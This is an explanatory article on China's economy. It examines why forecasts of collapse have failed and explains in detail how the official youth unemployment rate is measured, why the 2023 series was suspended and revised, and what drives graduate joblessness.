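# China's youth unemployment, population decline and growth figures, and why forecasts of collapse have failed

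## What the forecasts of collapse claim, and the background needed to judge them

For 25 years writers, investors and strategists have forecast that China's economy or its government would soon collapse. The American lawyer Gordon Chang set the pattern in 2001 with *The Coming Collapse of China*, and later forecasters have given new dates and reasons. No collapse had happened by any of the dates that have passed. On official figures, gross domestic product (GDP, the value of all goods and services a country produces in a year) grew by an average of 5.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *Highlights of 2026 Government Work Report* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was 4.5% higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026).

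Real strains have built up over the same period. Home sales have more than halved since 2021, and the population has fallen every year since 2022. In 2023, after youth unemployment reached a record, the government stopped publishing the rate for several months. The journalist Jan Krikke argues in Asia Times that forecasters who called China fragile have been right, while those who called its collapse imminent have been wrong for two decades. Some of the dispute is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use "collapse" for events as different as a few years of slower growth and a revolution.

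### China's economy since 1978

China's long boom began in December 1978, two years after Mao Zedong's death, when the Communist Party leadership under Deng Xiaoping started to dismantle central planning. Farm households were allowed to sell part of their crops on the open market, coastal zones opened to foreign investors, and private firms grew alongside state-owned ones, which still dominate banking and energy. According to official figures, GDP grew by an average of a little over 9% a year for the next four decades. Growth last peaked at 14% in 2007, then slowed to about 8% in 2012 and 6% in 2019. In 2025 output per head was 99,665 yuan, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). That is about $14,000 at the year's average exchange rate, or roughly a sixth of the American level, so China is still a middle-income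 country with room to catch up.

Almost every March the premier announces an annual growth target to the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The target is an instruction as well as a forecast, because provinces and cities set their own targets to match, and officials' careers have depended partly on hitting them. For 2026 Premier Li Qiang chose 4.5% to 5%, the lowest since 1991, as the Associated Press reported in *China just set its lowest economic growth target since 1991* (2026). The target for 2025 was "about 5%", and reported growth was 5.0%. The National Bureau of Statistics (NBS), which measures growth and also publishes the unemployment and population figures, belongs to the same government that sets the target. This gives outsiders a reason to suspect the growth rate, but it doesn't show how large any error is.

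Under household registration (hukou) rules dating from 1958, every Chinese citizen is registered in a particular place. The registration is usually inherited from a parent and, for most of the system's history, was either rural or urban. People can now move to find work, but the right to local state schools, better pensions and subsidised housing still largely depends on having a local hukou, especially in the biggest cities. The NBS counted 301 million migrant workers in 2025, defined as people with a rural hukou who work outside farming. Of these, 180 million worked away from their home area. The official urban share of the population, 67.9%, includes migrants who have lived in a town for six months. The share holding an urban hukou was a little under half in 2023.

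Two of the disputed figures depend on this system. Migrants who lose a city job and return to their village leave the urban labour force, so they are no longer counted in urban unemployment. The countryside also still has workers who could move to more productive jobs, which affects estimates of what ageing will cost the economy.

Housing drove much of the growth from the late 1990s, when the state stopped allotting homes through employers, until 2021. City governments raised a large part of their revenue by selling the right to build on urban land. Developers borrowed heavily and sold flats before building them, and families with few other places to put their savings bought second and third homes. In 2020 regulators capped developers' borrowing, and in 2021 Evergrande, one of the largest developers, defaulted. The slump that followed has not ended. Maciej Kalwasiński's *All quiet on the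 Eastern front* (2026), a commentary for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, reports that home sales in 2025 were less than half their 2021 level and that new projects covered the smallest floor area since 2002. It estimates that the slump may have reduced that year's growth by up to 2 percentage points. In December 2025 second-hand home prices fell in all 70 cities the NBS tracks. Property investment fell by a further 20.6% in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's Economy Grows 4.5% in Third Quarter as Property Investment Falls* (2026).

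The state has also limited how many children a couple may have. The one-child policy became national in 1980, with exceptions for many rural couples and for ethnic minorities. A two-child limit replaced it in January 2016, and a three-child limit followed in 2021. Births have still more than halved since 2016. Even a policy change that raised births would be slow to increase the working-age population, which China's statistics count from age 16. A child born in 2021 reaches that age in 2037.

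### Five meanings of "collapse"

Forecasters have used "collapse" to mean at least five outcomes: a slowdown, stagnation, a financial crisis, a collapse in output, and the fall of the regime. Researchers have a measurable test for each of these except stagnation, for which they have a rough yardstick.

A slowdown is a lasting drop to a lower rate of growth. *Growth Slowdowns Redux* (Eichengreen, Park and Shin, 2013) identifies a slowdown when GDP per head has grown by at least 3.5% a year over seven years and then grows at least 2 percentage points more slowly over the next seven. It covers only countries with an income per head above $10,000, in 2005 prices and adjusted for differences in the cost of living. The 2-point threshold is the gap between 3.5% and the roughly 1.5% that rich countries average (Eichengreen, 2011). By this definition, South Korea's growth slowed from 1989, and the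 country went on to become rich.

China has slowed too, with official GDP growth averaging about 11% in 2005–11, about 7% in 2012–18 and about 5% in 2019–25. The first drop was well over the 2-point threshold, and the second was close to it after adjusting for population growth. China's income in 2010, $7,129, was still under the $10,000 floor, but Eichengreen and colleagues counted the slowdown after that year as meeting their threshold. They noted at the time that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected growth to recover to more than 8.5% for several years. The economist Michael Pettis thought the drop was probably permanent, with more to come. Pettis, who was pessimistic about growth but did not predict a collapse, was right.

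Stagnation means growth so low, for so long, that a country stops gaining on richer ones. There is no standard cut-off, but the rich-country average of 1.5% per head is workable, because a middle-income country that stays below it for a decade is no longer catching up. Japan after 1991 is the usual example. Its GDP grew by only 1.2% a year between 1995 and 2002, the slowest rate in the G7 group of large rich economies, according to the economist Charles Yuji Horioka. Hayashi and Prescott (2002), in *The 1990s in Japan*, traced the lost decade to weak productivity growth and found that companies could still raise money to invest. Japan's political system did not change during this period. China is not stagnating on any current estimate. Even the Rhodium Group analysts cited by Kalwasiński, who are among the harsher critics of the official data, put real growth in 2025 at 2.5% to 3%.

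For a financial crisis, Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, supply the test. They are economists at the European Central Bank and the IMF, and they look for serious distress in the banks together with heavy intervention by the state. Losses are enough by themselves when they are severe, which means bad loans above 20% of all loans, closures of banks holding at least 20% of the system's assets, or rescue costs above 5% of GDP. Where losses are smaller or hard to measure, a crisis counts if the authorities have used at least three of these six tools:

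- freezing deposits or closing the banks for a time;
- nationalising important banks;
- spending at least 3% of GDP on repairing banks;
- emergency lending to banks above 5% of their deposits and foreign debts;
- guaranteeing banks' liabilities;
- buying bank assets worth at least 5% of GDP.

By the database's criteria, South Korea had a systemic banking crisis in 1997, with rescue costs of 31.2% of GDP. China had one in 1998, three years before Chang's book came out, when bad loans reached 20% of the total and the rescue cost 18% of GDP. Official growth that year was still nearly 8%, though some economists doubted the figure, and the party stayed in power. The database runs to 2025 and has no later Chinese entry, even among its borderline cases, which include Vietnam's troubles of 2022. The lack of a later entry is limited reassurance because, as Laeven and Valencia point out, policy can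 delay losses or shift them elsewhere, and a state that owns the largest banks has more room than most to do both.

In an output collapse, the economy itself shrinks sharply. NBER's *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870*, a summary of work by the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa, sets the threshold at a fall of at least 10% in GDP or consumption per head over a short period. The United States lost 29% of its GDP per head between 1929 and 1933. For China to cross the threshold within a year, growth would have to fall by more than 14 percentage points from its present rate. China has crossed it once under Communist rule, and the party stayed in power. On official figures, GDP fell by more than a quarter in 1961, after the Great Leap Forward, Mao's forced industrialisation drive, had caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

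The fall of a regime is a political event, but forecasters often treat it as the automatic result of an economic one. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leader and policy. The regime falls when those rules change, as in Iran in 1979, when clerics took over from a monarch and his circle. Egypt's regime survived the assassination of President Anwar Sadat in 1981 because Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, succeeded him under the same rules. By this test, if party colleagues removed Xi Jinping and chose a successor among themselves, the regime would not have ended. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2010 brought a change of regime. More than half of the regimes that broke down in that period gave way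 to another autocracy, so the end of a regime does not necessarily mean democracy.

Political scientists disagree about how far economic trouble brings down dictatorships. Adam Przeworski and co-authors concluded that economic crises do not destabilise them. Geddes and colleagues object that his team's data counted only transitions to democracy, and so missed every dictatorship that was replaced by another. This objection reopens the question but does not settle it for a party-state like China's.

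### From a bad indicator to a date

Most forecasters of collapse follow the same reasoning. They start from high youth unemployment, a shrinking population or growth figures that look false, conclude that the economy must be fragile, and predict that a shock will bring it down by some date.

Each step in a forecast of collapse can fail separately. The indicator may not measure what the forecaster thinks it does. A youth unemployment rate, for example, changes a good deal depending on how it treats students who want part-time work. Even if the indicator is sound, the problem it reveals may not be one that can cause a collapse. Graduate unemployment hurts families and reduces output, but it does not make a bank insolvent. If the economy is fragile, the shock may not come, or the authorities may contain it. A forecaster who is right about all of this can still be wrong about the year.

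The American bank failures of 2023 show that a shock can hit a real weakness without causing a systemic crisis. About 90% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the deposit insurance limit. On 9 March its customers withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits, and it failed, as did two other regional banks within two months. Laeven and Valencia do not class the episode as a systemic crisis. The government protected all depositors at the first two banks, the Federal Reserve opened a new lending facility, and emergency support peaked at about 1% of the banking system's liabilities. Someone who had correctly forecast trouble at Silicon Valley Bank would still have been wrong to predict another 2008 from the same facts.

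Because the links depend on one another, their probabilities multiply:

P(collapse by a given date) = P(indicator is bad) × P(fragile, given that) × P(shock succeeds, given both) × P(by that date, given all three)

If a forecaster is 70% sure of each of four steps, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of the whole forecast is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The 70% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows how a forecast can be unlikely to come true even when each step is plausible.

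Separating levels, trends and triggers also helps in judging these forecasts. A level is where an indicator stands at one moment, such as the 23.0% of China's people who were aged 60 or over at the end of 2025. A trend is the direction and speed of its change. That share is rising slowly, and governments and firms can see the rise coming decades ahead. A trigger is an event that turns a weakness into a breakdown. At Silicon Valley Bank, the uninsured share of deposits was a level, and the withdrawals of 9 March were the trigger.

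A few quarters of growth figures are an unreliable basis for a long-range forecast. Year-on-year growth in the four quarters of 2025 was 5.4%, 5.2%, 4.8% and 4.5%, an average fall of 0.3 points a quarter, and a straight line through those figures reaches zero in 2029. Growth was then 5.0% in the first quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the second, according to the NBS's *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Second Quarter* (2026). An economy also keeps expanding while its growth rate falls, as long as the rate stays above zero. At 4.3% a year, output doubles in under 17 years.

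Unemployment, ageing and doubtful GDP figures are levels or trends, which can support a forecast that China will grow more slowly or perhaps stagnate. A forecast that it will collapse by a given date also needs a trigger, such as a run on the banks or a split in the party leadership, and a reason to think that the state could not contain it.

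## How the youth unemployment rate is produced

The NBS calculates China's youth unemployment rate from a monthly household survey. The rate is the unemployed share of the youth labour force, which consists of young people who have a job or count as unemployed. In March 2023 this group made up a third of the 16- to 24-year-olds in China's towns and cities, and most of the rest were studying. Reclassifying some of these young people can shift the rate by several points without anyone gaining or losing a job.

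### The monthly survey

Until 2018 the main official measure of unemployment was the number of people registered as unemployed with their local authority. Migrant workers could not register in a city where they had no local status. More than 20 million of them lost their jobs in the financial crisis of 2008–09, yet the official rate barely moved, according to the South China Morning Post's *China unemployment rate*. The NBS started a sample survey in 2005. It began running the survey monthly in 31 major cities in 2009 and nationwide in 2016, according to the South China Morning Post's *China is taking a new approach to its jobless rate*, and began publishing the results monthly in 2018.

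The survey covers about 340,000 households, 250,000 of them urban, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' (2024) reply to a public enquiry. The manual for the 2022 survey, *劳动力调查制度* (National Bureau of Statistics, 2021), says that statisticians draw about 21,000 villages and urban neighbourhoods, giving larger ones a greater chance of selection, and then pick 16 households in each. A household takes part for two months, is left out for ten and takes part for two more, so half the sample stays the same from one month to the next.

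The sample includes dormitories at universities, factories and building sites, with each room counted as a household, but excludes school dormitories, barracks and prisons. In June 2026 the NBS switched to a new set of neighbourhoods, which it will use until 2031. The plan for that sample, the Xinjiang Bureau of Statistics' *2025年劳动力调查大样本轮换抽样方案*, also excludes people living in hospitals, care homes and religious institutions.

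Interviewers call between the 10th and the 16th of most months and ask about the week from the 3rd to the 9th. One member of the household can answer for the others, so a parent may describe a daughter's search for work.

The NBS aims for a margin of error on the national urban rate of no more than 2% of its value, or about 0.1 points when the rate is 5%. The manual sets no target for young people, who are a much smaller group. By a rough calculation, the 250,000 urban households contain about 12,000 young people who are in the labour force and not studying. With a sample of that size, a 17% rate has a margin of error of about half a point either way, and probably more because neighbours tend to resemble one another. A monthly change of 0.1 or 0.2 points is therefore not worth interpreting.

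### The tests for employment and unemployment

The interviewer first asks whether the person did at least one hour of paid work in the reference week. Odd jobs and part-time work count, so a student who tutored for an hour is classed as employed. So is anyone on leave, on holiday or in training from a job, and anyone who worked an hour unpaid in a family business. Workers whose employer has stopped work are still classed as employed if they are being paid or expect to return within a month of the stoppage.

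Everyone else answers questions about looking for work. A person is unemployed only if all three of these are true:

- they had no job in the reference week;
- they have looked for work in the past three months, or are waiting for a job that starts within three months;
- they could start a suitable job within two weeks.

The manual defines job search broadly, to include asking friends, reading job adverts and preparing to open a business. The two-week test is also lenient, because interviewers should normally record "yes" unless something unavoidable, such as medical treatment or a recent birth, prevents the person from starting work.

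The rate then follows from the formula in the yearbook glossary, the National Bureau of Statistics' *主要统计指标解释*:

unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100

Press reports often treat the youth unemployment rate as a share of all young people, when it is a share of the young labour force. In the Fortune article *China wants everyone to stop talking about the terrible economy*, Gordon (2023) wrote that 21% of people aged 16 to 24 were unemployed in June 2023, but the figure was 21% of the labour force in that age group. In March 2023, when the rate was 19.7%, 6.3 million of the 96 million urban young people were unemployed, or about 7%.

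### Who drops out of the rate

People who have no job and fail either of the other two tests are outside the labour force, so they are left out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction. They include discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they don't expect to find one. Interviewers record this reason, but the monthly release doesn't include a figure for it. Caixin's *More Young Chinese Are Giving Up on the Job Hunt, Study Says* (2025) reports that the number of discouraged workers is growing.

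The unemployment rate falls when unemployed people stop looking for work, because they no longer count as part of the labour force. If the young labour force were 18 million and included 3.1 million unemployed people, the rate would be 17.2%. If 500,000 of the unemployed then stopped searching, the rate would fall to 14.9%, although nobody had found work. Unemployment rises when people start searching again and do not find a job immediately. EconoTimes' *China's Youth Joblessness Stands at 18%* (2026) describes young people who had gone to Dali, a town in the south-west, to take a break from work and are now applying for jobs again.

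Under the manual, whether someone studying for an exam counts as unemployed depends on the exam. Preparing for a recruitment exam, such as the one for the civil service, is a form of job search, so a candidate who could start work within two weeks is unemployed. Someone who spends the year studying for postgraduate entry and does not look for work is outside the labour force. Commentators are therefore only partly right when they say, as they often do, that people studying for exams drop out of the figures. In practice, the classification also depends on how the person answering the survey describes the studying.

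The published rate covers only urban areas, so it leaves out rural young people, even though interviewers also visit about 90,000 rural households. It also leaves out migrants who have gone home, and the rural count treats them as employed if they work an hour on the family's land. The NBS says the urban rate includes migrants who stay in the cities. Analysts dispute how well it captures them, according to the South China Morning Post.

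### How the rules compare with those abroad

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for labour statistics, defines the unemployed as people who have no work, are available for it and have recently taken active steps to find it. The National Bureau of Statistics reproduces this definition in *主要统计指标解释*, a glossary of international indicators. The definition lets each country set the search period. The United States uses four weeks and requires people to be available at once unless they are temporarily ill, according to JILPT's *Definitions of unemployed* (2026), a comparison by a Japanese labour research institute. Britain and Germany also use four weeks, but they include people who can start work within two weeks, as China does.

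China's tests are therefore looser than the American ones, so more people count as unemployed. Someone who last applied for a job seven weeks ago is unemployed in China but outside the labour force in the United States. The same is true of someone who has only read job adverts, which American statisticians treat as passive search. The gap may be narrowing. The National Bureau of Statistics' *劳动力调查制度主要内容* (2023) lists a question about job search in the past three months, and the 2025 edition adds one about the past month. With both answers, the bureau can calculate the rate using either period.

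Critics have focused on the one-hour rule. Wang Mingyuan, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, argued in 2023 that the threshold was too low and that the survey struggled to capture gig workers, as Gordon reported. But ILO guidelines allow statisticians to treat one hour as "some work", according to the OECD, and the American survey applies the same minimum to paid work. The low threshold is meant to ensure that employment figures include all the labour that goes into a country's output.

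Perhaps few people work only one hour a week. The Philippine Bureau of Labor and Employment Statistics' *Understanding the "One Hour" Criterion in the International Standard Definition of Employment* (2011) found that their number was not substantial, and that raising the minimum by a few hours would hardly change total employment. Its figures are for the Philippines and predate the spread of delivery apps. Wang's objection still applies to a graduate who delivers meals 15 hours a week while looking for an office job. China counts that graduate as employed, but America would too, so the one-hour rule can't explain a difference between the two countries' rates. American statisticians also publish a wider monthly rate that includes people who work part-time because they can't find full-time jobs. The Chinese survey asks whether people want longer hours, and the answers could be used to calculate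 a similar rate.

### The old series, 2018 to June 2023

The NBS began the old series in 2018, when the youth rate was about 10%, according to *Disengaged Youth Threaten China's Great Rejuvenation*, an analysis on the Japanese site Nippon.com. The rate got little attention at first. *New Statistics amid Youth Employment Crisis?*, a blog post from the German university FAU, notes that the NBS did not include the 16–24 rate in its monthly press conferences until 2021.

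The rate reached 18.4% in May 2022, a record at the time, according to *面包与孩子*, a study of joblessness and births by Liu, Wang and Tang (2022). It peaked that year at 19.9% in July. In April 2023 it passed 20% for the first time, reaching 20.4% (The Wire China, 2023), then rose to 20.8% in May and 21.3% in June.

In a July 2023 article, Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, argued that the true youth unemployment rate in March might have been as high as 46.5%, against the official 19.7%. The Taipei Times (2023) called it an unusually public claim, given the curbs on negative accounts of the economy.

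### Zhang's 46.5%

Zhang, in *ACTUAL youth unemployment rate in China could be twice as high*, started from unpublished NBS data for March 2023. The urban population aged 16 to 24 was about 96 million. Of these, 25.7 million were employed and 6.3 million unemployed, which makes a labour force of 32 million. The other 64 million were outside it, 48 million of them students. That left 16 million who were neither studying nor in the labour force, and Zhang wrote that most of them were "lying flat", living off their parents without a job. The official rate was

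6.3 ÷ (25.7 + 6.3) = 19.7%

Zhang then treated all 16 million as unemployed, which adds them to both parts of the fraction:

(6.3 + 16) ÷ (25.7 + 6.3 + 16) = 22.3 ÷ 48 = 46.5%

The English translation gives the correct numbers in its text, but its formula has 630,000 unemployed and 2,570,000 employed, each a tenth of the correct figure. The misprinted formula works out to 87%.

Zhang called the result a maximum, because it assumes that all 16 million wanted a job and could have taken one. Some were ill or disabled, some were looking after children, and some were studying for postgraduate entrance exams. If half of them were counted as unemployed, the rate would have been 36%, and if a quarter were, 29%. The equivalent American measure adds only people who want a job, are available and have looked for one in the past year. Nobody outside the NBS can say how many of the 16 million would meet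 that definition. Even so, the official rate left out a group two and a half times as large as the one it counted as unemployed, and some of that group would have worked in a better job market.

Many readers misread the 46.5%. Caixin's *Did China's Youth Jobless Rate Really Hit 46.5%?* (2023) concluded that it had not, at least by the usual definition, but wrongly described the figure as the share of all 16- to 24-year-olds who were neither employed nor in school. Zhang's denominator was 48 million, which leaves out students who were not in the labour force, rather than all 96 million urban young people. The 22.3 million counted as unemployed were 23% of all urban young people, and the share neither employed nor in school was lower still, because some of the unemployed were enrolled students looking for work. Shao and Dong (2024), in *如何理解青年失业率统计口径调整？*, a note by analysts at a Chinese broker,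 warn that confusing the population with the labour force is a common way to overstate Chinese unemployment.

### Suspension and a new series

On 15 August 2023, when the July figure was due, the NBS stopped publishing unemployment rates by age. Its spokesman, Fu Linghui, said that labour statistics needed improvement (Cheng 2023, *NBS suspends release of youth unemployment rate*, China Daily). He said that more than 65 million of the 96 million urban young people in 2022 were students, and that opinions differed on whether students looking for work before graduation belonged in the labour force (quoted in Baker-Brian 2023, *China Won't Publish Youth Unemployment Data Amid 'Improvements'*). He also said the age range was a problem because it included teenagers who wanted a summer job while their families supported them (the consultancy Trivium China 2023, *Summertime sadness…suspended*).

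The NBS resumed publishing the youth unemployment rate on 17 January 2024, with students excluded. Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024) reported a rate of 14.9% for December 2023 and a new rate of 6.1% for non-students aged 25 to 29. Kang Yi, the head of the NBS, said the bureau added the older group because most Chinese have only just left education at 24 and nearly all have settled into work by 29. Kang also said that the urban population aged 16 to 24 included an average of almost 62 million students and about 34 million non-students in 2023 (Kankanews, 2024).

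Kang's and Zhang's figures can be combined to estimate how many people the change removed from the calculation. If 62 million young people were students and 48 million of them were outside the labour force, about 14 million students were working or looking for work. Subtracting Zhang's 16 million from the 34 million non-students leaves 18 million non-students in the labour force.

| Urban people aged 16–24, 2023 (millions) | In the labour force | Outside it | Total |
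|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 14 | 48 | 62 |
| Non-students | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Total | 32 | 64 | 96 |

These numbers are approximate, because Zhang's are for March and Kang's are averages for the year. With Fu's figure of 65 million students for 2022, the split would be 17 million and 15 million. Either way, the new series covers only about half of the labour force that the old one did.

Excluding students lowers the rate if students in the labour force are more likely than non-students to be unemployed, and they probably were. If the non-student rate in March 2023 was 14.9%, the figure later published for December, then 2.7 million of the 6.3 million unemployed would have been non-students. The other 3.6 million would have been students, with an unemployment rate of about 26%. The assumption may be wrong, but a high rate for students is plausible because many were in their final year and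 applying for their first full-time job.

The old and new series cannot be joined into one line. The fall from 21.3% in June 2023 to 14.9% in December combines the effects of the new method, the season and any real change in the job market. Season alone can account for a good part of it, since the old series fell from 19.3% in June 2022 to 16.7% that December with no change in method. The NBS has not published earlier figures for the new series or later ones for the old, so nobody outside it can separate the effect of the new method from any real change in the job market.

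### Reading the new series

Millions of students graduate each June and stop being counted as students in July, many without a job. In 2024 the new rate rose from 13.2% in June, its lowest so far, to 18.8% in August, according to the data provider CEIC's *China Surveyed Unemployment*. The rate then drifts down as graduates find work or stop looking. The old series also peaked in summer, but it started rising earlier in the year because it included students who applied for jobs before they graduated.

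The useful comparison is therefore with the same month of earlier years.

| New series (%) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 14.2 | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| July | 17.1 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| August | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| September | 17.6 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| October | 17.1 | 17.3 | 17.2 |

The youth unemployment rate reached 18.9% in August 2025, the highest since the new series began, as DW's *最新数据：中国近五分之一青年人失业* (2025) reported. It reached 18.9% again in August 2026, when the rate was 7.5% at ages 25 to 29 and 3.9% at ages 30 to 59, according to Cheng's *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026). In such headlines, "record" refers only to the new series.

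Summer peaks have been flat for three years, while the spring rate has risen by 0.7 points each year. China Daily's *Pro-hiring policies yield jobs* (2026) correctly reported that the May 2026 rate of 15.6% was the lowest in 11 months, but it was also the highest May rate in the series. The December rate also rose, from 14.9% in 2023 to 16.5% in 2025, the figure in Caixin's *China Youth Unemployment Falls to 16.5%* (2026).

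In October 2026, the latest month available, the youth rate was 17.2%. The rate for ages 25 to 29 was 7.3%, and the overall urban rate was 5.1%, according to Eastmoney's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). International comparisons need care. *Youth unemployment in China* (Goldin, 2024) compares China's 14.9% in December 2023 with an OECD average of 10.5%, but the OECD rate includes students who work or look for work, and the new Chinese rate does not.

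### Was dropping students concealment?

The NBS had good reason to stop combining students and other young people in one unemployment rate. Nearly two-thirds of urban young people are students, and an undergraduate who can't find weekend work is in a different position from a graduate who can't pay rent. Kang argued that a combined rate hides the condition of people who need a job to live on. The youth labour force of 32 million also included 14 million students, so a change in how many of them wanted part-time work could move the rate by itself.

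International practice, however, is to include students who are working or looking for work, so the new rate is hard to compare with those of other countries. It also leaves out final-year students when many are searching hardest. Michelle Lam, an economist at the bank Société Générale, told Bloomberg that young people may stay in education because the job market is so poor. The rate now excludes them even if they apply for jobs while enrolled. The NBS could have addressed both concerns by publishing the rates with and without students side by side.

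The suspension is harder to defend. It followed three consecutive record months, just as the year's graduates were about to push the rate higher. The NBS went on publishing the overall urban rate, which looked normal. In September Fu said that youth employment had shown a "marked improvement" in August but gave no rate, according to Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Employment Improving But Provides No Proof* (2023). The NBS invited suspicion by citing good news from data it was withholding. It had also stopped publishing consumer confidence that spring, according to Gordon.

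Officials withheld the rates for July to November 2023, which can fairly be called concealment whether or not their work on the method was genuine. Some of that work evidently was genuine, since the published outline of the 2025 survey includes a question about full-time student status that the 2023 outline lacks. The new series has not hidden high youth unemployment, because the NBS has since published rates of nearly 19% in three successive summers.

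The main remaining fault is that the NBS has not published the new rate for the months before December 2023. It should be able to calculate those figures, since Kang gave the average number of students and non-students for the whole of 2023, which means the NBS could already tell them apart. Until it publishes them, outsiders can't tell whether young people who have left education are more or less likely to be unemployed now than in the summer of 2023.

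## What high youth unemployment says about the economy

In October 2026 about one in six people in China's young urban labour force was out of work, not counting students. Commentators give five main causes: record numbers of graduates, degrees that do not match the available jobs, weak demand since the property slump, the rules the government imposed on tutoring and internet firms in 2021, and the use of artificial intelligence for junior office work. How much each cause contributes matters for forecasts, because a surplus of graduates will shrink in time, whereas unemployment caused by weak demand can spread to workers of every age.

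### More graduates from smaller cohorts

It seems odd that a country running short of young people cannot employ the ones it has. The explanation is that university enrolment grew faster than the cohorts shrank. China had about 24 million births in 1990 and about 16 million in 2004, and people born in those years reached the usual graduation age of 22 in 2012 and 2026. Over the same period the number of graduates rose from 6.8 million to 12.7 million. The 2026 total was a record, 480,000 higher than in 2025, according to China Daily. The arithmetic is simple:

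graduates = births 22 years earlier × graduates per birth

Births fell by a third, but graduates per 100 births rose from 28 to 80. The figure of 80 overstates the share of young people with a degree, because the official total counts people again when they finish a master's, but the rise is still very large. When the government decided to expand enrolment in 1999, the country had 850,000 graduates, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's army of young graduates should be considered assets, not liabilities*. Graduates were 6% of their age group around that time, according to a calculation in Asia Times (2023).

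The number of graduates will keep growing for several years. Registrations for the gaokao, the university entrance exam, fell from 13.4 million in 2024 to 12.9 million in 2026, partly because fewer people are retaking it. But universities and junior colleges admitted 10.7 million students in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's Baby Bust Hits Primary Schools as Enrollment Plunges* (2026), and most of them will graduate in 2028 or 2029. The population aged 18 to 22 is also rising, because births stayed relatively high until 2016. Caixin Global's *China's Shifting Demographics Set to Reshape College Admissions* (2026) projects a rise from 79 million in 2025 to a peak of 91 million in 2034, then a 31% fall by 2040.

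Huai Jinpeng, the education minister, expects the number of students in higher education to peak in 2032, according to Asia News Network's *China's primary school population peaks, middle school to follow* (2025). Graduate numbers should therefore peak in the early or mid-2030s. The shrinking population will eventually ease competition for entry-level jobs, but that will take most of a decade.

Graduation explains the summer peak in youth unemployment fairly well. The rate rose 4 points, from 14.9% in June 2026 to 18.9% in August. Goldman Sachs' *Why has youth unemployment risen so much in China?* estimated in 2023 that graduation season adds 3 to 4 points. Analysts quoted in TechNews' *法人：畢業潮加 AI 衝擊，中國青年失業率恐重返 20%* (2026) expected the rate to return to 20% within two months, but it did not. It is harder to explain why the rate was already nearly 15% in June, before the new graduates arrived.

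### Degrees and vacancies

High youth unemployment partly reflects a shortage of the jobs many graduates want. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers 752.6 million adverts posted on China's five leading recruitment sites between January 2022 and June 2026. Employers asked for a bachelor's degree or more in only 28% of them. The sites over-represent urban and white-collar jobs, so the share among all vacancies is probably lower. Inexperience seems to be a smaller obstacle, since about half the adverts did not require experience.

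Zhang Dandan, the economist who produced the 46.5% estimate, has studied job applications with a vice-president of the recruitment company Zhaopin. *How is AI reshaping the employment market?* (Zhang and Li, 2025) reports that in 40% to 45% of applications, the candidate either had more education than the job needed or had studied the wrong subject. The share had risen sharply among applicants who came close to being hired. Applying takes little effort, so the 40% to 45% figure may include many applications from people with little chance of getting the job. The rise among those who were nearly hired is better evidence, because it suggests that graduates are settling for jobs that don't match their education.

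Many graduates also hold out for state jobs. More than half of workers with a college degree had state-sector jobs in the 2010s, although private and other non-state firms employed most urban workers, according to SCCEI's *Job Preferences and Employment Outcomes of China's College Graduates*, a Stanford research brief. Many graduates spend long periods preparing for civil service exams before they look for other work. This waiting has drawbacks, but it reflects graduates' preferences as well as the number of jobs available.

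### Weak demand

The property slump has hurt the job prospects of educated young people, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Root of China's Growing Youth Unemployment Crisis* argued in 2023 that property and construction hardly matter to this group, who look mostly to services. Few of them would work on building sites, but developers and estate agents employed large sales forces, and families whose homes lose value spend less in shops, restaurants and travel firms, which hire many young people. The share of job adverts that were for sales and business development fell by more than 5 percentage points between 2022 and early 2024, according to Li (2025), in *Large language models affecting jobs*.

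The industries that have replaced property as a source of growth need fewer workers. In input-output models cited by the Beijing News reporter Zhang (2026) in *10月失业率降到5.1%，就业大局稳住了*, high-tech industry creates clearly less employment and labour income than property or services. These models trace how spending in one industry reaches others. Growth of 4% to 5% therefore produces fewer jobs than it used to. Wu (2026), in *China's youth unemployment rate edges down in May as economic strains persist*, reported that the war in Iran also raised companies' costs and dented their confidence in 2026.

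When sales weaken, firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. In Kellogg Insight's *Is Chinese Youth Unemployment as Bad as It Looks?* (2023), the economist Nancy Qian pointed out that Chinese employers are reluctant to lay off older staff, who have experience and are protected by labour law. New entrants are therefore the ones who struggle to find work. Weak hiring would produce high unemployment among the young and low unemployment among older workers, so the low rate for older workers doesn't prove that demand is healthy.

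Unemployment is also high among slightly older people. The rate at ages 25 to 29 reached 7.7% in March 2026, the highest since the NBS began publishing it, according to Hong Kong Labour Rights Monitor's *China's youth unemployment crisis deepens*. This suggests that graduates need more than time to find a first job, since the trouble would otherwise fade by their late twenties.

### The 2021 rules on tutoring and internet firms

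In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, hoping to relieve pressure on children and their parents. The industry had employed more than 10 million people, according to *Dreams die young for China's private tutors* (Cai), and was a common first employer for graduates. *Biting the hand that teaches* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used online job adverts and company registrations to measure the damage, and found that most of the industry's adverts had disappeared within four months.

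Regulators were tightening control of internet companies at the same time. Qian (2023) wrote that the technology sector had cut hundreds of thousands of jobs since mid-2021, and blamed both the pandemic and the new rules. Lockdowns, the property slump and the crackdowns overlapped in 2021 and 2022, so nobody can say exactly how much each raised youth unemployment.

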